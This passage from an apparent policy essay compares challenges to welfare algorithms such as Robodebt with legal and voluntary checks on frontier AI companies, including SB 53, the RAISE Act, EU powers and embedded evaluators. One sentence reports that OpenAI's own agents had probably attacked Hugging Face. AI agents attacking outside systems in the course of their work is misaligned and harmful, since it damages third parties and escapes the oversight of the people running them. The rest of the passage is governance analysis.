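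Stewart's method of classifying doubtful cases also builds some of the result into the data. He recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. But people with a specific claim are more likely to win regardless of which documents they have seen. He also classified all the cases himself, though he rechecked 50 of them two weeks later and mostly agreed with his first judgment. Some of the study's totals differ between tables, but the discrepancies are too small to affect the main pattern.

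Stewart would let people test the system used to decide their case. Someone who received an adverse decision could submit up to 50 altered versions of their case and see whether the result changed. A Robodebt claimant could have entered the real dates of her job and seen the debt fall from A$6,793.80 to zero. But only licensed representatives could test fraud detection systems, which would include most welfare risk scores. Claimants would also need to know about the right and have the energy to use it, and very few of Robodebt's recipients got even an internal review.

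His measure of success also doesn't require a change in conduct. Amato's case would count, but so might a US$60,000 settlement after which a company kept using the same software.

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, examined in more detail what happened after a challenge. They drew 87 candidate cases from academic studies, news coverage and the AI Incident Database, and kept 43 in which identifiable people had made concrete demands of an identifiable organization. Three researchers classified the cases and discussed the 12 on which they disagreed. Because the team looked for variety and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed nothing different, the sample can show what kinds of response exist but not how common each is.

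Organizations responded in six main ways. They denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted who could challenge them, defended the algorithm, kept it secret, or made limited concessions while delaying the rest. The Australian government did all six at one time or another. Its treatment of Masterton is an example of the last, as is the response of Arkansas officials, who adjusted individual cases but resisted an audit of the formula that had cut disabled people's home care.

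Four of the 43 disputes ended within a year. In one, in 2020, the British government withdrew an algorithm that had set students' A-level grades, shortly after Prime Minister Boris Johnson had called the results "robust" and "dependable". Students could see the harm at once and knew who was responsible, and the government could use teachers' grades as a cheap alternative. Robodebt had no such alternative, because any accurate method would have eliminated the forecast savings. Pi and colleagues conclude that neither publicity nor a strong coalition can make up for the lack of a feasible alternative.

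The slowest case concerned disabled people in Idaho, whose care budgets the state calculated with a formula it called a trade secret. They argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a settlement that required the state to replace the formula. By 2026 the state had still not fully carried out the settlement. An agency can therefore take years to change after a ruling.

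### Outside checks on AI companies

The welfare cases suggest two tests for outside checks on frontier AI companies: whether outsiders can compel a company to act, and whether they see the raw evidence or only the company's account of it. The Ombudsman fell short on both in 2017. The tribunal saw the evidence in individual cases and could cancel a debt, but it couldn't stop the scheme. The Federal Court could publicly declare the method unlawful, but the government conceded before it did so.

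| Outside check | Can it compel? | Does it see raw evidence? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Fines, but no power to order a pause | Mostly company reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Fines | Mostly company reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's biometric privacy law | Damages, through private lawsuits | Yes, through court disclosure | Tested, but covers only biometric data |
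| EU powers over general-purpose models | Yes, up to withdrawal of a model | It can demand it | Available since August 2026, essentially untried |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Yes | Regulators can demand it | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Yes, as far as the company allows | One pilot review found serious weaknesses |
| White House accord | No | Depends on the auditor's access | Signed in September 2026, untried |

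California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to US$1 million for each violation. A one-month pause would cost Anthropic about US$3 billion in revenue, so pausing would be cheaper only if the company faced about 3,000 maximum fines. The law's main effect is more likely to be making false statements an offence. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Mondaq reported its start date in April 2026, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

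These reporting duties have the same weakness as the Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry, because the company decides what to write down. A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI needed several days in July to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A lawsuit can go further. In the case California brought against OpenAI in November, the state can ask the court to order the release of internal records, but the outcome is probably years away.

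Illinois lets individuals sue companies that collect biometric data, such as face scans, without consent. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software, argued that the law didn't apply to it because it was based in New York, but Pi and colleagues report that the court rejected this argument. European regulators have fined Clearview several times, but it has largely avoided paying because it has no office or representative in the EU. The makers of the leading AI models can't easily avoid paying such fines, since they have European customers to lose.

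The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over these companies. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about US$68 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about US$2 billion. That is two-thirds of the US$3 billion in revenue that a one-month pause would cost it. But the Commission would have to use these powers against American companies whose products European businesses depend on, and nobody knows yet whether it would.

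Anthropic and OpenAI have promised employee-level access to embedded outside evaluators. In the earlier pilot review of OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses that no reporting law would have uncovered, but they couldn't make the company fix them. An evaluator's main power is to publish, and a company that can veto or delay publication can leave unfavorable findings in draft, as happened with PwC's report in 2017. Evaluators' contracts should therefore specify what they may publish and when, and should bar the company from ending their access during an investigation.

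The White House accord is weaker. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September, and the Associated Press reported that it was meant to let the industry "self-police". It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit, but no one can enforce it in court. The accord could still be useful if the auditors see raw records and publish what they find. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor will be in much the same position as PwC was.

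Lawmakers have postponed the European rules most relevant to welfare agencies. The EU's AI Act treats systems that determine whether people can get public benefits as high-risk, and requires risk management, human oversight and records that regulators can inspect. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that they will now apply to benefit systems from 2 December 2027. A tool like the Dutch risk score would then be covered. Robodebt probably wouldn't be, because the act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and Robodebt's averaging was such a rule.
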